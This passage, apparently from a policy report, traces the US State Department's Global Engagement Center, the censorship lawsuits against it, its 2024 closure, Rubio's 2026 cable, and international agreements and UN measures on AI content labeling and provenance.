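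By then, the center was concentrating on text and could not yet focus on audio or video. Goux described software that compared large numbers of articles to find state media content reappearing in local outlets, including content altered to avoid detection. Generative AI probably made such content harder to find, because a propagandist can have a model reword every sentence, as the operators of DC Weekly did, instead of changing a few words by hand.

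In June 2024, Blinken described the million-articles-a-day program to his staff as a State Department program. He did not say that the center ran it, so it is unclear from his description what the center used. The department had, however, acquired the rapid translation that Rubin had feared in the hands of adversaries a year earlier. At the same event, the department's AI chief, Matthew Graviss, mentioned Northstar, another new tool, which collected and translated social media posts for diplomats. The Washington Times (2024) observed that such tools might let the department pursue the center's goals even if Congress closed it.

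### The free-speech dispute

Blinken argued in Seoul that manipulation itself threatens free expression, because it interferes with people's freedom to form opinions. Rubin's approach to countering it was to reveal the source and leave the content alone. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave the example of a Bulgarian who hears on television that the United States has bioweapons in Ukraine and may well believe it. The same viewer would judge the claim differently if the broadcaster had to say "Russia says the United States has bioweapons in Ukraine". Rubin had told Ching that it was not wrong for countries to present their point of view, only to hide that they were doing so.

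This is a serious free-speech position, since a label adds information without removing any. But Rubin also wanted countries to treat their information space as sovereign, like their land or airspace, and to punish covert foreign messages with sanctions or criminal penalties. A government could use the same idea of sovereignty to keep out criticism it dislikes.

Labeling also depends on correct attribution. The center distinguished between proxy sites, which the US government had found to be under Russian direction or influence, and "fellow traveler" sites, which had no such direct links but spread similar falsehoods and associated with the same people. Labeling a proxy reveals a hidden tie to Russia, but the people behind a fellow traveler site may have reached their views independently, and calling the site part of Russia's "ecosystem" can discredit people who have concealed nothing. Jon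 Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who was glad the center existed, warned at the same event of "a risk of McCarthyism" if Americans came to dismiss their opponents as mouthpieces for foreign powers.

In 2023, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led by its chairman, Michael McCaul, wrote to Blinken that the center had "subsidized censorship of free speech and disfavored opinions" through grants, partnerships and awards. They said this had particularly hurt established conservative media. The House Committee on Small Business opened its own investigation.

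That December, Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the department and Blinken. They alleged that the center had funded and promoted tools for rating news sources, partly through an online collection called Disinfo Cloud. They said some of these tools had listed the two outlets as unreliable, which drove away major advertisers. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures Important Win*, the center had "actively intervened in the news-media market" when it had authority only to counter foreign propaganda.

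The center's leaders replied that they did not work on American speech. Scherling recounts that Rubin told The New York Times that "what we do not do is examine or analyze the US information space". Goux said that the center shared information about foreign tactics with technology companies but did not tell them what to do. Both statements could be true without answering the lawsuit, which concerned how other organizations used tools the center had supported. Tools for rating foreign propaganda sites can also rate American sites.

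No one disputes that Kimmage openly promoted Disinfo Cloud and the center's program for testing tools in 2021. The plaintiffs still had to prove that the center's support contributed to their loss of advertising and that this violated the First Amendment. Right Now Oregon's *Justice Department settles case over alleged Biden era social media censorship efforts* (2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss the case and allowed both sides to gather evidence. That ruling let the claims proceed but did not decide whether they were true.

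By April 2026, the department had new leadership that agreed with the plaintiffs, and it settled the case before trial. It promised not to use technology to "knowingly or intentionally suppress, censor, demonetize, or downgrade" Americans' protected speech, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026). The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented the plaintiffs, said in *In Historic Settlement, NCLA Strikes Fatal Blow to State Department’s Censorship* (2026) that the department had also acknowledged that its clients' speech was constitutionally protected. That acknowledgment is not an admission that the department suppressed the speech, and even the Justice Department's announcement of the settlement described the censorship as something the lawsuit "alleged".

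In a separate case, a Louisiana judge banned many of the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies in July 2023. *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (Masnick, 2026), a scathing account of that ruling, describes how an appeals court cut back most of the order and the Supreme Court threw out the rest in 2024. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

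In 2026, the Trump administration's own campaign against censorship also faced a First Amendment challenge. A federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy after finding that a coalition of researchers was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected views and work on content moderation, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*.

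### Closure and the 2026 cable

The center's legal authority was due to expire at the end of 2024. Blinken told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in May that the center was "a critical tool for countering the threat of information manipulation" and urged members to extend its authority. Congress did not, and the center closed on 23 December 2024.

Some of the center's work continued for a few months in a new office called Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2025) saw this as the Biden administration's way of sidestepping Congress. Marco Rubio, Blinken's successor, abolished the new office on 16 April 2025. Rubio said it had been used to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans", though no court had reached that conclusion. He argued in The Federalist, which was one of the plaintiffs, that Americans did not need "an obscure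 agency to 'protect' them from lies". Scherling saw the closure as unilateral disarmament while adversaries continued their campaigns.

Within a year, Rubio asked diplomats to take up much of the center's mission. In a cable that leaked at the end of March 2026, he told embassies and consulates to "take an assertive stance" against anti-American propaganda and covert influence. *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that welcomed the cable, lists the five goals he set: counter hostile messages, expand access to information, expose adversaries' behavior, amplify local voices that favor the United States, and tell "America's story".

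Exposure therefore remains official policy, but the method has changed. The center employed specialists who combined intelligence with public evidence and published reports under the department's name. Rubio gave the work to individual embassies and put more emphasis on persuasion, with help from local influencers, academics and community leaders. Embassies know their host countries well and were already monitoring local media when the center existed. But they are less able to recognize a single campaign running across 13 countries, as the center said it had done in Latin America. Neither FDD nor Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site critical of the cable, describes a central team or detection software to replace the center's.

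Rubio also recommended Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X that lets users add context or corrections to posts. The notes leave the original post in place, as Rubin's labels do, but they can correct its claims, while Rubin mainly wanted audiences to know who was behind it. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the April settlement bars the department from promoting technology that fact-checks Americans' protected speech, so diplomats may have to be careful when an American repeats a foreign claim.

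The cable also tells embassies to coordinate with the US military's psychological operations units. Such units have supported embassies for decades, and the center also worked with the Defense Department, so this is a smaller change than it may seem. But Reuters reported in 2024 that the military had secretly used hundreds of fake accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against Chinese vaccines. That campaign broke the rule Rubin was urging on other countries, that a government should put its name to what it says abroad. FDD warned that messaging local people see as manipulative could backfire and damage US credibility.

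## The agreements and AI rules meant to make democracies more resilient

While exposing Russian campaigns, the Global Engagement Center also encouraged other governments to build similar offices. In January 2024, the State Department announced the Framework to Counter Foreign State Information Manipulation, a set of five commitments it offered to friendly governments. The department said in a statement quoted by VOA that a "transnational threat requires a coordinated international response". The Latin American campaign shows why, since any one of the 13 countries would have seen only its own part of it.

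The Framework did not deal with AI specifically. The department addressed AI that spring in the Democratic Roadmap, a cyberspace strategy and a UN resolution. None of these four documents created legal obligations.

### The Framework and its agreements

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada endorsed the Framework together on 16 February 2024. Their statement, Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by Canada, United States and United Kingdom* (2024), lists its five areas:

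- National strategies and policies: governments should act against foreign manipulation instead of only monitoring and reporting it, while protecting elections and free expression.
- Governance structures and institutions: each government should put a particular office in charge.
- Capacity: each should have the staff and technical tools to detect foreign campaigns.
- Civil society, independent media and academia: governments should support these groups and learn from them.
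- Multilateral engagement: countries should work through international organizations to make up for what each lacks in information and skills.

All five were requests to governments, and none mentions AI. DFAT's *Memorandum of Understanding on Countering Foreign State Information Manipulation*, which Australia's foreign ministry signed with the United States in August 2024, restates the five areas in full, also without mentioning AI. The three governments came closest to mentioning it in February, when they spoke of resisting the threat "as technologies continue to emerge and adapt". A government could meet all five commitments without doing anything about AI, although software for detecting deepfakes would count as a technical tool under the third area.

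By September 2024, 21 countries in Europe, Africa, North America and the Indo-Pacific had endorsed the Framework, according to a State Department announcement distributed through Public (2024), a press release service. Many also signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States, a written statement of what the two governments intend to do together. Japan had signed one in December 2023, before the Framework existed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed US-Japan Memorandum of Understanding to counter foreign information manipulation*.

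Blinken signed the Finnish memorandum himself on 4 April 2024, at a NATO meeting in Brussels. The two countries promised to share more information about foreign disinformation, exchange best practices and align their policies with the Framework, RFE/RL reported. He signed a similar memorandum with Italy about two weeks later, according to another announcement on Public. Agreements with Côte d'Ivoire, Poland, Australia and Estonia followed between May and September. The memoranda differed slightly in emphasis. The Ivorian one referred to filling "capacity gaps", allAfrica reported, while the Polish one included building capacity for programs against disinformation, according to JURIST's *US and Poland sign Memorandum of Understanding to counter information manipulation* (2024).

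The memorandum with Australia shows how little such an agreement required of either government. It assigned the work to a working group that the two governments had set up in 2020. Australia's foreign ministry and the State Department, including the Global Engagement Center, jointly led the group. The two governments expected to review the agreement every year for four years, but it set no targets, so they had no fixed standard for those reviews. The memorandum was "not legally binding", cooperation depended on available funds, and either government could end the arrangement by writing to the other. The Global Engagement Center closed less than five months after the signing.

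### The Democratic Roadmap

The State Department's cyberspace bureau wrote the Democratic Roadmap, which Blinken announced in Seoul. It consists of recommendations to governments, companies and civil society groups around the world. Munch (2024), in *Department of State publishes Democratic roadmap to build civic resilience*, sets out its four steps:

1. Draw attention to digital manipulation as a threat to society.
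2. Recognize that building information integrity, meaning people's access to accurate and reliable information, can be consistent with freedom of opinion and expression.
3. Strengthen the ability of digital platforms to help the public withstand manipulation.
4. Give priority to the risks of generative AI, particularly in the elections of 2024.

The second step is more cautious than Blinken's speech. He told the roundtable that manipulation directly threatens free expression, which makes fighting it sound like defending free speech. The cyberspace bureau wrote only that fighting disinformation and protecting free speech "can be" compatible, which leaves open the possibility that some measures against disinformation could violate free speech.

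Platforms received the most specific requests. The bureau wanted them to be more open about how their algorithms promote or demote content, their privacy policies, their use and sharing of personal data, political advertising, and the labeling of AI-generated content. Only the labeling request is specifically about AI, but the one about algorithms may matter more. As Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out, AI does not make falsehoods cheaper to distribute, and a platform's algorithms strongly affect how far they spread.

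The fourth step came late, on 18 March, more than two months into the election year. A platform that wanted to label AI content still had to build or buy the software, write rules for its use and train staff. The recommendations may have encouraged companies already planning labels, but they were unlikely to produce new systems in time for most of the year's voting.

### The cyberspace strategy and its task force

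In May 2024, the State Department combined its work on AI rules and disinformation in the *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*. Blinken wrote the preface. The strategy set priorities for American diplomats over the next three to five years, and one of its lines of work was to "Defend Information Integrity".

The strategy describes the danger of AI more fully than the Seoul speech. It says that hostile states and advances in technology, "especially AI-enabled human-machine interactions", were making possible the "rapid, large-scale, and targeted dissemination" of synthetic content. DC Weekly's operators achieved that kind of speed and scale. There is less evidence that targeting matters, since tailoring arguments to individuals added little in the British chatbot experiments. The phrase "human-machine interactions" is vague, but it at least suggests conversation,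 and those experiments found AI more persuasive in conversation than in a written message.

The department planned to act on this mostly through other bodies. It was leading the OECD's information integrity hub with France. It was also seeking more supporters for a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had issued in October 2023. Under the code, developers should create reliable ways to authenticate content and trace its origin, "where technically feasible", so that users can recognize AI-generated material. The code was voluntary, as were the safety commitments that 15 AI companies had made to Biden in 2023.

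In the strategy, the department also announced plans for a US interagency task force on synthetic content. It wanted the task force to win commitments from other countries to label their authentic government content and detect synthetic content. The government set up the task force by November, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Interagency Task Force to Advance International Engagement on Content Authentication* (2024). The task force was to work with other governments on technical standards, training and public awareness. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that applying these measures to official communications would be a key focus. The task force had about two months before Biden and Blinken left office.

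### Resolution 78/265

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024, three days after the Seoul speech. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports that the United States consulted more than 120 countries on the text. The US representative told the Assembly that AI-generated content could undermine political debate in a year when more than half the world's population would choose their leaders.

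The UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) deals chiefly with economic development and with helping poorer countries gain access to AI. In the preamble, however, the Assembly warns that improper or malicious use of AI could "undermine information integrity and access to information". In paragraph 6(g), it encourages governments to promote "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms – such as watermarking or labelling" to "enable users to identify information manipulation" and to tell authentic content from content that AI has made or altered. It also calls for more media and information literacy.

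These are weak requests. The Assembly "encourages" governments to act "where appropriate", in line with their national priorities, and asks for watermarks or labels only "where technically feasible and appropriate". Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a government can ignore the paragraph without breaking any law.

Blinken had said in Seoul that the resolution would contain measures against "AI-enabled disinformation". Paragraph 6(g) covers such measures but does not mention disinformation or elections, or single out foreign states. SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* noted that the word "deepfake" is also missing. This broad wording probably helped the resolution pass without a vote in an Assembly that includes China and Russia, because a government that deceives its own citizens can support watermarks in principle without giving up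 much.

The resolution also covers only AI "in the non-military domain", so it is unclear how far it applies to operations like the Moscow news-site network that the GRU paid for. The sites were civilian in form and aimed at voters, but the GRU is part of the Russian armed forces.

The Assembly asked governments directly, and companies only indirectly, to develop these tools. Another UN text, reproduced in ITU's *Information Integrity*, calls directly on technology companies to identify AI-generated material and certify where content comes from, using labels, watermarks and other techniques. This is also an appeal, and the companies decide how to respond.

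### How a label gets from the AI model to the viewer

The Roadmap, the strategy and the resolution all favor content provenance: technical marks or records that show where a piece of content came from and whether AI made it. For a video or image, the process has three stages:

1. A developer builds its AI model to mark everything it produces. The mark may be a record attached to the file, or a watermark, a pattern in the picture or sound that software can detect but people usually can't notice.
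2. Someone uploads the file to a platform, whose software looks for the mark.
3. If the software finds one, the platform displays a label to users.

Content Credentials, which use an open technical standard called C2PA, are one kind of attached record. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes them as "tamperproof metadata", which is information stored with a file about its origin, history and any changes, including whether AI generated it. "Tamperproof" means that people can't secretly rewrite the record, though they can still lose or remove it. A screenshot of a marked image doesn't include the original's record, and some software drops the record when it saves or compresses a file. A watermark is part of the picture, so it survives copying better, but heavy editing can damage it.

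The bigger weakness is at the first stage, because a hostile state can choose a model that adds no mark. The sanctioned Moscow center and, reportedly, the CopyCop network have run AI on their own machines. Someone who controls a copy of an open model can generally turn off or remove its marking software, so American companies could follow the G7 code perfectly without affecting these operations.

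Written text is even harder to mark. When a reader copies a paragraph from an article, such as those DC Weekly published, into a social media post, no file record is copied with it. Developers can hide a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, but rewriting can remove it. *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, from the American science policy group FAS, urges NIST, the US standards agency, to issue guidance on tracing text. NIST had already reviewed existing methods for authenticating and labeling content and the scope for further standards.

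Even when every stage works, an AI label doesn't show whether a video is truthful. An honest campaign video made with AI would get the same label as a malicious one. Editing the clip of Rahul Gandhi required no AI, so a detector for AI content would have missed it. A full history of the file might have revealed the cut, if the camera and the editing software had both kept one. Labels could also make some unlabeled fakes more believable, because viewers used to seeing labels may assume that a video without one is real.

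Provenance is more promising for proving that something is genuine. The task force's focus on government content made sense because a foreign ministry that publishes a video wants its mark to survive. Viewers could check a supposed statement by a minister against the ministry's own record. Marks from cameras might also weaken the liar's dividend, since politicians would find it harder to dismiss a recording with a reliable history. But many embarrassing recordings come from people whose phones or apps don't record that history.

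### Whether warnings and training change minds

A label works only if it changes how people respond to the content. Participants in the experiment with the Trump and Harris chatbots knew that an AI would try to persuade them, which is more than people would learn from most labels, and their views still shifted. Since all of them knew, the experiment can't show whether the effect would have been stronger without disclosure.

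Telling people about bias may do more, since the study of perceived political bias found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is biased. This finding gives some support to Rubin's idea of naming the government behind a message. Readers who are told that Russia paid for an article have a reason to doubt its argument, while readers who are told that AI wrote it may not. But Rubin's label requires investigators to find out who was responsible, because a platform's software can't determine that from a watermark.

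The department also hoped that media literacy, the skill of judging sources and claims, would help. The Framework, the Roadmap and the resolution all encouraged it in some form. Teaching people to check claims before sharing them is useful against both old and new methods, even if Russian software developers don't cooperate, but people have to want to check. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that many people seek out falsehoods that suit them, better skills will do more for the undecided than for committed partisans.

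People also need a reliable source to check claims against. A careful Texan who heard the accusation against James Talarico in October 2026 and asked Gemini or Copilot about it the next morning could have received an answer confirming the falsehood. Media literacy courses that focus on suspicious posts and websites would also have to teach people to question chatbots' answers, and to wait when no trustworthy outlet has yet examined a claim.

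### What happened to the agreements after Blinken

The Framework had powerful opponents in Washington by early 2025. MRC Free Speech America, part of the conservative Media Research Center, put it first in a list of 57 Biden-era "censorship initiatives". The group's *Initiative #1* (2025) said that the Framework called for governments to fund censorship organizations and to direct technology companies to censor disinformation.

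The Australian memorandum does not support the second charge, because its version of the five areas doesn't mention technology companies or content removal. The first charge depends on what counts as a censorship organization. The Framework encouraged governments to support civil society and independent fact-checking, and critics of the Global Engagement Center regarded some fact-checkers and source-rating companies as part of a censorship system.

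The group's leaders wrote to Rubio asking him to end American support. Darren Beattie, a senior State Department official, replied, "These frameworks are all cancelled!" In early September 2025, the department notified European countries that it was ending the memorandums, the Financial Times reported, citing three European officials. On 17 September, the department announced publicly that the United States had "ceased all Frameworks to Counter Foreign State Information Manipulation", along with "any associated instruments", according to a statement quoted by MRC Free Speech America.

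Meduza's *U.S. tells Europe it's withdrawing from joint effort to combat foreign disinformation* (2025) reports that Rubin called the U.S. withdrawal a "unilateral act of disarmament". He estimated that about 22 European and African governments had signed memorandums, while the State Department had counted 21 endorsements across four regions. The Decoder's *The State Department is withdrawing from anti-disinformation pacts with European partners* reports that he also warned AI was likely to increase the risk from disinformation.

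Rubin was defending his own program. By the time the agreements were canceled, the center and its successor had both closed, so the partners had already lost the specialists who would have shared information with them. The cancellation still mattered because a later administration could have assigned the agreements to a new office, but would now have to negotiate them again.

The officials who revealed the notices did not speak publicly under their own names, and The Independent also attributed its account to "European officials". Analysts at EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, described a wider break. They cited a series of posts on X in spring 2025 that portrayed the EU's work against disinformation as "censorship of dissenting views" by a "global elite", and said American objections to European regulation of social media were also about economics. If they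 are right, the United States had gone from working with European governments on disinformation to criticizing their policies, which makes a quick replacement for the memorandums unlikely.

The Atlantic Council's *In the fight against foreign information manipulation* proposed a domestic substitute: expanding programs like the Ohio Cyber Reserve, which trains students, businesses and local governments in cybersecurity and helps respond to attacks. Reserve members could learn to recognize deepfakes and coordinated campaigns, then work with local media and community leaders to provide accurate information quickly. This would preserve Blinken's idea of resilience without a State Department office, though a state reserve would have little access to foreign governments or secret intelligence.

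Rubio's 2026 cable restored some of the work abroad but, as far as FDD describes it, not the agreements. FDD's examples suggest why cooperation between governments would help. In one, China forged documents claiming that the United States had created biological warfare labs in Taiwan, to convince Taiwanese people that America was unreliable. Taiwan's government would be well placed to detect such a forgery, and the American government to show that the labs did not exist.

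The quoted text of the September announcement did not mention the Democratic Roadmap or the cyberspace strategy. By then, the elections that the Roadmap's most urgent request concerned were over. The strategy depended on American diplomats to carry it out, and a new administration could set other priorities without formally withdrawing it.

Resolution 78/265 remains in place. The United States can't cancel it alone, as it did the memorandums, because the whole General Assembly adopted it. Other governments can still cite paragraph 6(g) when they ask for watermarks or labels, but they can't use it to force American companies to provide them.
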